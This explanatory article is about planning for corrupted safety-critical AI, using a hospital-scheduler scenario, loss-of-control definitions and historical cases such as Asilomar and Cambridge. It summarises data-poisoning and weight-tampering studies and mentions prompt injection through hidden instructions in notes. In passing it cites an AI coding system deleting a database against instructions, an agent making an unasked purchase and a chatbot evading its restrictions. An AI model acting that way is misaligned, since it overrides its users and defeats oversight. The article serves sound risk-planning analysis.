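# Public discussion of failure scenarios for safety-critical AI, and how societies plan for a corrupted system

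## What does it mean for a safety-critical AI system to be corrupted?

Public discussion of AI failure scenarios means openly examining, before any accident, how an AI system that lives or essential services depend on could fail, and what a society should have ready if it does. A corrupted system still runs but no longer does what its operators and users rely on it to do, and its failures are among the hardest to prepare for. Nuclear regulators, chemical companies and computer scientists argued over how openly to discuss their worst accidents long before AI reached hospitals and power grids. The debate about AI takes much of its vocabulary from those fields, but some of the terms fit poorly with a system that keeps running after it goes wrong.

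### The terms

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure could kill people, seriously damage property or harm the environment. *Safety Critical Systems* (Knight, 2002) gives roughly that as the customary meaning, and *Safety Critical*, a reference page from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, gives a similar definition. Knight thought the usual list of medical devices, airliners, reactors and weapons was too short. He added the computers behind electricity, water, transport and telecommunications, because a long loss of the emergency telephone number, for example, will kill people. One of his cases was the London ambulance service, which switched from manual dispatch to a computer system all at once on 26 October 1992. The system worked at first but nearly stopped as demand rose during the day. Many ambulances left late, and Knight saw good reason to think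 that people died or were injured as a result. His wider definition suits AI better because it covers any system whose failure can kill, injure or cut off an essential service, even one that only schedules or recommends.

A failure scenario is a written account of how such a system fails, what follows and whom it affects. The US Department of Homeland Security adopted a similar definition in 2010, which the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon reproduces under *Scenario (risk)*. The definition covers a hazard, what the hazard strikes, the surrounding conditions and, where appropriate, the consequences. The department calls a scenario that has happened an incident. Planners write scenarios for analysis, training and tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions in an invented emergency.

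Nobody can prepare for every scenario, so planners choose which ones to consider. The worst case is the most harmful failure scenario they agree to consider, and the planning basis is the set of accidents that an emergency plan officially has to handle. Physics does not determine either one. *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1978), a report on reactor emergencies by a joint task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes options ranging from no planning at all, on the grounds that a serious release is unlikely, to planning for the "worst physically possible accident", however improbable.

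A contingency plan states in advance who will act if a failure occurs, what authority they will have and what steps they will take. It usually includes a fallback, which is another way to keep a service running when its usual system is unavailable or untrusted. For a computer system, the fallback is often people doing the work by hand. NIST's *contingency planning* (2016), a glossary entry from the US standards institute, lists manual work among the usual options but notes that it is typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

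Risk communication means telling people about a danger and what they can do about it, as in a leaflet that explains to a reactor's neighbours when to stay indoors. Public deliberation requires more of the authorities, because people outside the responsible bodies discuss the matter with good information and can influence the decision. When the NRC proposed to write the task force's planning zones into its rules, it undertook to present the proposal to state and local governments, utilities and other interested parties, and it thought public comment would probably lead to significant changes. A comment period is a limited form of deliberation because the agency frames the question and makes the final decision, though it gives the public more say than a leaflet does. Both risk communication and public deliberation can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading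 true information. For example, an account of how a system fails may help somebody who wants it to fail.

### How a system becomes corrupted

Someone can corrupt a model by tampering with the data it learns from. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this with The Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (fragments of words) with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to pass on medical errors. The effect was modest, with harmful answers rising by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. A larger model trained on more sound text is not necessarily safer. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 planted documents compromised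 models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters.

Someone can also tamper with a model after it has been trained. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, planted false medical facts without harming its performance on other medical tasks. These are all laboratory results, which show that such tampering is possible but don't measure how often it happens.

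An attacker can take over a sound model while it is in use. Many systems read documents as they work, and instructions hidden in a web page or a clinical note can change the model's behaviour. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* says this is often a more pressing danger than poisoned training data for tools that look things up or take actions.

A faulty update can corrupt a system without any attacker. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagined a maker of driverless taxis that updates all its cars to brake when their cameras recognise a human face close to the windscreen. Engineers test the feature by stepping in front of moving cars, and it works. Then buses in several cities carry advertisements showing a singer's face. The taxis brake sharply whenever they come near one of these buses, causing thousands of collisions.

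Finally, a system may pursue aims that nobody intended. Arnold and Toner's example is software that runs a utility's power stations for profit. During a long heatwave it raises and lowers output minute by minute to exploit soaring prices, earning the company a great deal of money. In the fifth week dozens of turbines fail and blackouts spread, because the designers had not accounted for wear on the equipment. Although the software followed its instructions throughout, it counts as corrupted because the operators and their customers were relying on it to keep the power on. Both stories are fiction, though Arnold and Toner based most of their scenarios on incidents that had already happened.

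An operator who sees only the outputs may not know which of these has occurred, and the remedies differ. Restoring last month's version fixes a faulty update, but it doesn't remove instructions hidden in patient notes or correct a mistaken aim that every version has shared.

### Why a broken system is easier to plan for

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to software that protects computers in hospitals, banks and many other organisations. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. The affected services included portals for patient records, fetal monitoring, staff rosters and systems that track patients through a hospital. Most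 services came back within six hours.

The outage was serious, but a crashed computer is easy to notice. Tully and colleagues detected the outage from outside by probing the hospitals' internet services every few hours and recording which ones did not respond. A corrupted service would have responded, so they would have recorded it as healthy.

Ordinary contingency plans have the same gap. NIST's entry on contingency planning is about recovery "after a disruption", and one of its definitions of *contingency plan* starts from "a perceived loss of mission capability". A corrupted system may cause no disruption and no loss that anyone perceives, in which case nothing would prompt the hospital to use its plan.

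Inspecting a system's outputs may not reveal that it is corrupted. Alber and colleagues found that their corrupted models matched clean ones on the tests that researchers routinely use to evaluate medical models. Many jobs also have no agreed right answer to check against. Knight described tests of the software meant to shut down Britain's Sizewell B reactor in an emergency. The software passed 48% of them, but for many of the others the testers could not determine whether it had passed. A treatment schedule is hard to check for the same reason, because two competent planners would draw up different ones.

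Corruption can sometimes be detected. Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Such a screen depends on facts established independently of the model. Medicine has these for diseases and drugs, but nothing comparable for deciding who should get a particular operating slot.

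Many users may also share one model. When only one hospital's system fails, a neighboring hospital can take some of its patients, and staff there can notice that their own results look different. If both hospitals use the same corrupted model, both have the same error, and comparing their results won't reveal it. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail.

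Deciding whether to switch off a system that appears to work is hard, even when there is good reason to suspect it is corrupted. Switching it off will certainly cause disruption, and the harm this is meant to prevent may turn out to be imaginary. Someone must also have the authority to order the shutdown, which is unnecessary for a broken system because it has already stopped.

### A corrupted update on a Friday night

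Suppose that one AI model schedules treatment for all the hospitals in a region. It decides which patients come in, on what day, and to which scanner or operating theatre. On a Friday night the supplier sends a corrupted update, and the model starts moving some urgent patients down the list. It still answers every request, the theatres are full, and each schedule looks reasonable by itself. Few senior staff are at work. A nurse may notice that one scan has slipped by ten days, but only someone looking across all the hospitals could find the pattern. Nobody in the region knows whether an attacker altered the update or the supplier made a mistake. If the update had crashed the scheduler instead, the staff would have known at once that they needed the paper lists.

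### Is that a loss of control?

Laws and company policies on AI increasingly refer to loss of control, which broadly means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Whether the Friday night update qualifies depends on the definition. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that covers the scheduler, which no longer follows its operators' intentions. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal lists behaviour contrary to a system's instructions, which seems to cover it too.

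The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, defines loss of control much more strictly, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition. The hospitals can switch their scheduler off, so by this definition they have not lost control of it. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". On the loosest reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own restrictions is an example.

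In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues tried to resolve this disagreement. Definitions from other industries did not help, because there "loss of control" can mean a skidding car, exposed personal data or a missing radioactive source. They instead looked for scenarios in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept a passage if it explained in detail how an AI system could bring about an outcome that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Forty scenarios met this test, but only 12 gave enough detail for a rough estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. The others involved disrupted infrastructure, engineered pandemics, war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

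From these Stix and colleagues derived three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? | Concrete scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, easily | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, such as extinction | No | 4 |

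The $1.4 billion cutoff comes from a US government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation. Since no concrete scenario fell below it, Stix and colleagues concluded that the term should not cover smaller events. This excludes incidents such as a coding system deleting a company's database against explicit instructions and an OpenAI agent making a purchase without asking its user.

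That conclusion depends heavily on how Stix and colleagues chose their material. They selected works that consider the effects of future AI progress, and people writing about that have little reason to work out a minor mishap in detail. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because it is easy to put a dollar figure on. They also used a single dollar estimate for both the severity of a scenario and the difficulty of stopping it, so their graph cannot show cases where the two differ. The count of 12 out of 40 is more reliable, and more troubling for planners, because most of the published scenarios lack the detail about consequences that a contingency plan would need.

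On the Apollo scale, the Friday night update is probably a deviation. A weekend of badly ordered treatment in one region could kill patients and still cost far less than $1.4 billion, and the means of stopping it are within reach. Stix and colleagues accept that a health-based measure might be used instead of money. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which the moment control is lost may be hard to pinpoint, especially in advance. The hospitals would face a small version of this problem. The minute the update arrived is on record, but no planner could have set in advance the point at which a careful person should stop trusting the schedules. An emergency plan that takes effect only at a loss of control, in the 2026 report's sense, would not apply to the hospitals, however many patients were harmed.

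## Why discuss worst cases in public?

The region's hospital planners could write up the Friday night update as a failure scenario, rehearse it among themselves and keep it confidential. Anyone who wants to share it with patients, nurses and local officials has to explain why such an unlikely failure deserves a plan and what outsiders would add to the planning.

### Why plan for an unlikely failure?

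The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have a serious accident eventually, an idea he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) traces the danger to two features. A system is complex, in his sense, when no operator can immediately foresee the consequences of an action. It is tightly coupled when each step follows so quickly from the last that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. In a system with both features, small faults can combine in ways nobody had imagined, and staff have no time to work out what is happening. By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents are inevitable, even if they are rare.

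Extra safeguards may not help. Perrow thought they make a system more complex and so can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

The first edition of Perrow's book came out in early 1984, before Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A reviewer in *MIT Technology Review* (2000) was too generous in judging that these disasters bore out Perrow's warnings perfectly, because investigators who look for unexpected interactions after an accident can usually find some. Researchers who study organisations with unusually good safety records are also more hopeful than Perrow about what careful management can achieve.

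The hospital scheduler has only one of Perrow's two features. Nobody can foresee how moving one patient will affect all the others, but hours or days pass between a bad schedule and a missed operation, so staff have time to act if they notice the problem. An AI system that balances a power grid would give its operators far less time. Prevention can fail in either case, so operators need a plan for responding when it does.

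Lee Clarke, another sociologist, argues that planners should consider what is possible as well as what is probable, an approach he calls possibilistic thinking. In *Possibilistic thinking* he points out that large disasters are so rare that their odds are hard to calculate. In the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives the example of an airline passenger who knows that a crash is very unlikely but also knows what will happen if the plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet. Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about the consequences as well as the odds. He also compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, but that comparison is weaker, because insurers set their prices from good records of how many people die at each age, and nobody has such records for corrupted AI systems.

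Clarke's *Worst Cases* (2005) described the flooding of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina caused it. Yet by his own account that disaster was "predictable and predicted", so officials who relied on ordinary probabilities should also have prepared for it. Montgomery and Nelson (2020) studied policymakers' use of fictional scenarios about AI and concluded that possibilistic thinking avoids some of the errors people make with probabilities but remains open to others.

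Baum (2018), in *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, made a similar case about the most extreme scenario, in which AI that can reason across many subjects escapes human control. He noted that the US Congress had NASA track large asteroids in the 1990s, although the odds of a collision were only about one in 5,000 per century. He thought the odds of an AI catastrophe over the coming century could be as high as one in a hundred, or even one in ten. Astronomers can base their estimates on counts of asteroids, but Baum based his on the pace of research and how worried the experts were. He acknowledged that distinguished scholars thought the danger remote or impossible.

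In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin complains that if a harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives an enormous number. Nate Soares, who ran an AI safety research institute, told Conn that attention should go where it would be most useful, which may not be to the largest risk. Usefulness is a better guide for planners than the size of the disaster. Hospitals, for example, can do a good deal about a corrupted scheduler, starting with keeping an up-to-date paper list.

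### Four arguments for openness

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | People who bear a risk should have a say in it. They can't have a say in a failure that nobody has described to them. | People at risk should hear about the worst case and be able to influence what is done about it. |
| Knowledge | A good plan depends on local facts. Outsiders know some facts that planners miss. | Planners should show outsiders the scenario before they settle the plan. |
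| Performance | Many plans rely on how ordinary people behave. People can't follow a plan they have never heard of. | The public should learn its part before the failure. |
| Incentive | Operators care about their reputation. A published account of a possible failure puts it at stake. | An operator who must publish such an account will work harder to prevent the failure. |

### Consent

Planners who leave a failure out of their plans are deciding that some people will face it without help. Jasanoff argued in *Technologies of Humility* (2003) that experts' claims to objectivity can hide such judgements from public debate. Baum made a similar argument about AI, writing that developers should design systems to agreed standards but "must not decide alone what those standards will be".

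Consent in the strict sense is impossible, however. A patient can't opt out of the region's scheduler, and one patient's refusal can't stop everyone else from using it. She can at most take part in a collective decision, and even that may make little difference in practice. Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, warned that public consultation often comes too late to change anything and that many people lack the knowledge or money to use it. Openness can also intensify a dispute by giving each side more material to use against the other.

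People left out of a decision may still object to it publicly. In 1998 rumours spread that Monsanto would acquire a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped farmers replanting part of their harvest. The Rural Advancement Foundation International, a campaign group, named it "Terminator" technology, after the film, and its worldwide campaign forced the company to back down. Jasanoff saw this as the public assessing a technology for itself after official processes had failed to do so. The consent argument therefore supports giving people a hearing early enough to change the plan, but it does not require publishing every technical detail.

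### Local knowledge

Governments usually assess dangers with predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. Jasanoff called these "technologies of hubris" because they make people too confident that the analysis is complete. Toxicologists, for example, refined their tests of single chemicals even though people were exposed to several at once. At Bhopal, a leak from a US-designed factory killed thousands of people. The chemical industry afterwards improved its accounting and risk communication, but nobody developed a method for assessing the dangers of moving a technology into a very different industrial culture.

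She proposed adding "technologies of humility", meaning settled habits of asking about what the experts don't know. Planners would ask what a project is for, who will be hurt, who benefits and how anyone can know. For the scheduler, they would have to ask whether its purpose is to fill operating theatres or to treat the sickest patients first, since a corrupted version might fill the theatres but fail to put the sickest first. They would also ask which patients are least likely to complain when their appointments are moved, which a receptionist may know better than the supplier.

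Clarke's examples support the premise about local facts. Engineers' lists of critical infrastructure include power grids and telecommunications, but he would add undertakers in a severe epidemic and first-grade teachers if a toxic cloud is drifting towards a city. He also thinks resources should go to local people because they are the first to respond. Outsiders know about the consequences and the fallback, and planners should consult them on those, but the examples don't show that outsiders can judge how likely a model is to fail.

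### Plans that nobody can carry out

In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke (1999) examined plans for rebuilding society after nuclear war, evacuating people after a reactor meltdown and cleaning up huge oil spills. He called them fantasy documents, meaning plans that reassure people but could not work. Reviewing the book, Guillén (2001) describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out the lines of command, the transport available and who would replace anyone who died. In the early 1980s, members of Congress asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills.

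Planning to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear accident is closer to the problem hospitals face. Moving hundreds of thousands of people takes a long time even if everyone cooperates, and planners could not assume that emergency workers would stay at their posts rather than look after their families. Electricity companies had based much of their planning on storms and floods, which they understood well. A hospital would make the same mistake if it reused its plan for a crashed computer as its plan for a corrupted one.

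The performance argument is strong when many people have to act, as in an evacuation. It is weaker for the scheduler, because only staff must be able to run the paper lists, and most patients would just need to know whom to call about a suspicious delay. Publication alone is also not enough. Organisations write fantasy documents largely to reassure outside audiences, so requiring them to publish a plan could produce more such documents. In the Postal Service's case, people who could demand answers read the plan and asked an obvious question.

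### Pressure on the operator

An operator has more reason to fix a weakness that customers, neighbours and journalists can read about. This works only if someone reads the account and can penalise the operator, for example by taking business elsewhere. It is also easier for the operator to describe a milder failure than to fix the weakness. The chemical industry provides some evidence on whether publication changes behaviour in practice.

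Planning can also make an operator less careful. Clarke noted that staff may neglect prevention when they believe an effective plan is in place. Guillén complained that Clarke's book is inconsistent, sometimes taking this view and sometimes holding that fantasy documents don't affect daily work, though he suspected the more pessimistic view was right. Even a sincere effort could go wrong if an operator responds to public pressure by adding safeguards that make the system harder to understand, as Perrow feared. Of the four arguments, this one depends most on how the disclosure rule is written and who enforces it.

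### Do vivid scenarios make people ignore the odds?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known reason for caution. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. He described an experiment in which participants said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. For the $20 loss, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, the median answers were $7 and $10.

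In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer from about $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the average rose from about $133 to $241, a proportionally smaller rise. The difference between the two rises was not statistically significant, so the shock experiment is better evidence. Sunstein also cited studies in which discussing a small risk made people more worried, even though most of what they heard was credible reassurance.

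If Sunstein is right, a vivid story about the Friday night update could lead the public to demand money for fallbacks when the same money would save more lives in an ambulance service. People could make this mistake without panicking. But they can only neglect a probability if someone can estimate it, and Sunstein allowed that when nobody can assign probabilities, people "might do well to focus on the worst case". Nobody can yet say how often a hospital scheduler will receive a corrupted update. Planners still have to distinguish failures that have precedents from failures that someone has only imagined.

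People also neglect probabilities in the opposite direction, by treating a small risk as zero. In one study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people who were told how small the chance of dying on a single trip was said they would not wear a seat belt. That risk is considerable over a lifetime of trips and across a whole population. In his New Republic article *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein wrote that some people had ignored official warnings about Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, and he recommended vivid reminders of past disasters to get their attention. The tendency he warned about can therefore be useful when the public is complacent.

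Comparisons with familiar risks can reduce the effect of outrage on how threatened people feel. In one set of experiments, outrage about radiation from nuclear waste affected people's sense of threat about as much as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk. After people saw comparisons with normal risk levels, the effect fell to that of roughly a 2,000-fold increase, which is a large improvement but still discouraging. Some readers will remember only the story in a public scenario, but it should still state how likely the scenario is or say that nobody knows.

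### Can a scare feed on itself?

Individual misjudgements can spread through a society. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the observation that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. If a few people say something is dangerous, others who know little about it may believe them, and some who disagree may keep quiet to avoid disapproval. As more people repeat the claim, examples come to mind more easily and the claim seems more plausible. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and thought that activists, companies and officials sometimes start one deliberately to advance their aims. Their examples of harmful cascades included the fear of Alar, a chemical used on apples.

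A frightening AI scenario could set off such a cascade, and regulators might then spend years on the wrong failure. But Kuran and Sunstein credited cascades with overcoming public apathy and starting debates on neglected problems. Complacency can also cascade when members of a group keep assuring one another that nothing can go badly wrong.

They wanted to insulate civil servants from mass demands for regulation, which would limit the public's influence and so conflicts with the argument from consent. They also wanted an easily accessible database of scientific information about risks, so that people would depend less on rumour. A well-documented scenario published before an accident could also reduce that dependence, provided that sceptics can challenge it in public without being shouted down. Otherwise, people who privately doubt it will stay silent, and others will take their silence for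 agreement.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think that discussing AI catastrophes takes attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The computer scientist Dan Weld raised a milder version of this worry with Conn in 2017. He supported research on the distant danger but feared that it distracted people from simpler systems with too much power, such as the trading software that lost Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes.

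Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how great their impact would be, although the first two studies did not include every measure.

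The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted *P* value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
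| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The studies found little evidence that reading about catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. Only one rating of immediate harms fell among people who had read the existential headlines. In the second study, they rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

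Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. They did not study years of such headlines, or what happens inside a ministry with a fixed budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, and cites researchers who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Even if the public still cares about present harms, a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns eight of them to extinction scenarios has two left for hospitals.

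Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to get people involved. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. The researchers were looking for messages that would mobilise the public, but their finding fits the higher ratings that Hoes and Gilardi's participants gave to immediate harms. The Friday night update is a nearby harm too, and a hospital that plans for it would also be better prepared for an ordinary error in the waiting list, which is one of the present harms the critics want people to discuss.

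## Can people without technical training judge a technical worst case?

The usual doubt about public deliberation is that people can't judge a failure they don't understand. A receptionist may know the patients well, but she can't tell whether a supplier's update has altered a model. A similar difficulty arose in the 1970s, when nobody knew how dangerous a new kind of genetic experiment might be. Biologists tried to settle the matter among themselves in 1975, and a year later the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents to look at it again.

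### The scientists' conference at Asilomar

The technique, known as recombinant DNA, joins genetic material from different organisms. Some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting had discussed the hazards. About 150 people attended that meeting the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast.

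Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructed the four-day conference from tapes and interviews. Berg settled the invitation list himself. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the end. On the third morning the participants received an open letter in which Science for the People, a watchdog group, insisted that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". They never formally discussed the letter. That evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that the public would demand a say, and Fredrickson thought the warning only made them more determined to finish the job themselves.

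They had until noon the next day, so the organisers spent the night drafting a statement that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for the more hazardous ones. One biologist protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its final wording, but only four or five people voted against it. The day after the vote, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

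*The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) notes that scholars of science have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. The participants had a stake in the outcome because strict rules could delay their own research. They were also less expert on the worst case than their credentials suggested. After one working group proposed its safety rules, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics asked which of its members had handled organisms that could cause one. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. They knew how to build a new organism but much less about how it might spread. Similarly, an engineer may understand a scheduling model without knowing which delays will kill a patient.

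The participants' training still mattered. Some of them worked late one night designing a gene-carrying virus that would be less likely to survive outside the laboratory, which no panel of residents could have done.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments at a safety level called P3, the second highest of four. The Cambridge City Council held two crowded hearings. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the building, "such as a Frankenstein". According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments and decided to set up a review board. It later extended the moratorium by three months.

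The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents "from different walks of life" for the board. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of biologists because the dispute had started among scientists, and he thought it would be extremely hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already taken a side.

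According to Cambridge Day (2026), none of the Cambridge panel's members had done biological research, but they were not a random sample of the city. At least four worked in medicine or public health, including a specialist in infectious diseases. A structural engineer and two former city councillors also served. The members' backgrounds limit what the case can show about whether ordinary people can judge a technical danger.

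Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board was to review the new federal safety guidelines, the methods for checking that laboratories followed them, and the procedures for accidents such as a fire. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory designs and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would. *From Controversy to Cure* describes their visit to MIT, where the biologist Phillip Sharp explained what the researchers planned to do. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours.

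The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra conditions. At the council, Vellucci proposed a complete ban. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci voted for the board's proposals only after his ban failed, and that he filed an affidavit to record his opposition. The council passed the law 9–0 on 7 February 1977.

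City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contains some technical requirements, such as testing the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics. Many of its other conditions are about people:

- Laboratories had to write a safety manual and train all their staff.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include laboratory technicians and at least one outsider from the community.
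- Laboratories had to investigate any unusual illness among their workers and report it to the city's health commissioner.
- A new city committee would review proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the commissioner could close the laboratory.
- Nobody could carry out experiments more hazardous than the P3 level allowed.

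National Library of Medicine archivists point out that the training and the technicians' seats went beyond the federal guidelines. Both are sensible additions, because technicians are likely to be the first to fall ill or notice a broken rule, and people could see that without knowing any genetics.

Scientists on both sides respected the result. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Eventually* quotes George Wald, a Harvard biologist, praising the board's "sober judgement", and says that Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with him about the research, was also impressed. It is harder to say whether the board judged the danger correctly. Nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research in the 50 years since, but that would also be true of Cambridge if the city had banned the research entirely. The board also started from the federal guidelines, which drew a good deal on Asilomar. It improved a plan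 that experts had written, which is easier than writing one. Hospital planners would probably want to give their patients the same task.

### How a citizens' panel works

Governments now use more formal versions of the Cambridge board. A citizens' jury usually has one or two dozen members, while a citizens' assembly may have a hundred or more. The main difference from Cambridge is that chance decides who serves. For the hospital scheduler, a jury might work like this:

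1. The regional health authority sets a question, such as "When should hospitals stop using the scheduler, and which patients should come first while they run on paper lists?" It also promises to reply to the answer in public.
2. Organisers send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen addresses. From the people who volunteer, they draw lots for a group that matches the region in age, sex, education and so on. They pay the members for their time, so that people who can't afford to give up a weekend can still take part.
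3. An advisory group of people who disagree with one another checks the briefing material. The supplier, a doctor and a critic of the scheduler would each have to accept it as fair.
4. The members question witnesses and can ask for new ones. They then talk in small groups, with a facilitator who stops confident speakers from taking over.
5. They draft recommendations, vote on them and publish the results, including minority views.

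In this procedure, members decide how much disruption is worth accepting to avoid a hidden harm, and who should bear it. They don't have to estimate how often an update will go wrong, which the experts can't do either. To make these decisions, they need to understand what the scheduler does and what its failure would look like from a ward, but not how engineers built it.

### Do people learn and change their minds?

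Some of the clearest figures come from deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them discuss the subject and question experts, and then survey them again. Between 1996 and 1998, electricity companies in Texas held eight such polls on how to meet future demand. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy at an event called America in One Room. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there fell from 79% to 40%. Participants in these polls usually also answer more factual questions correctly at the end.

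Changes this large are evidence that people don't only defend the opinions they arrived with. The new opinions may not be better, though, since a slanted briefing could change opinions just as much. The Texas polls are the more useful comparison for AI because their subject was technical, although the participants were weighing known options rather than an unfamiliar failure.

### Who sets the question, and who has to answer?

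Organisers can decide much of the result by choosing the question. Sullivan asked the Cambridge board about safety, and the debate around it was mostly about accidents. George Church, a geneticist who worked on the research as a student, told The Harvard Crimson that people "completely ignored" the possibility of deliberate misuse. A jury that heard only about faulty updates could overlook an attacker in the same way. Letting members call their own witnesses helps only if one of them thinks to ask about attacks.

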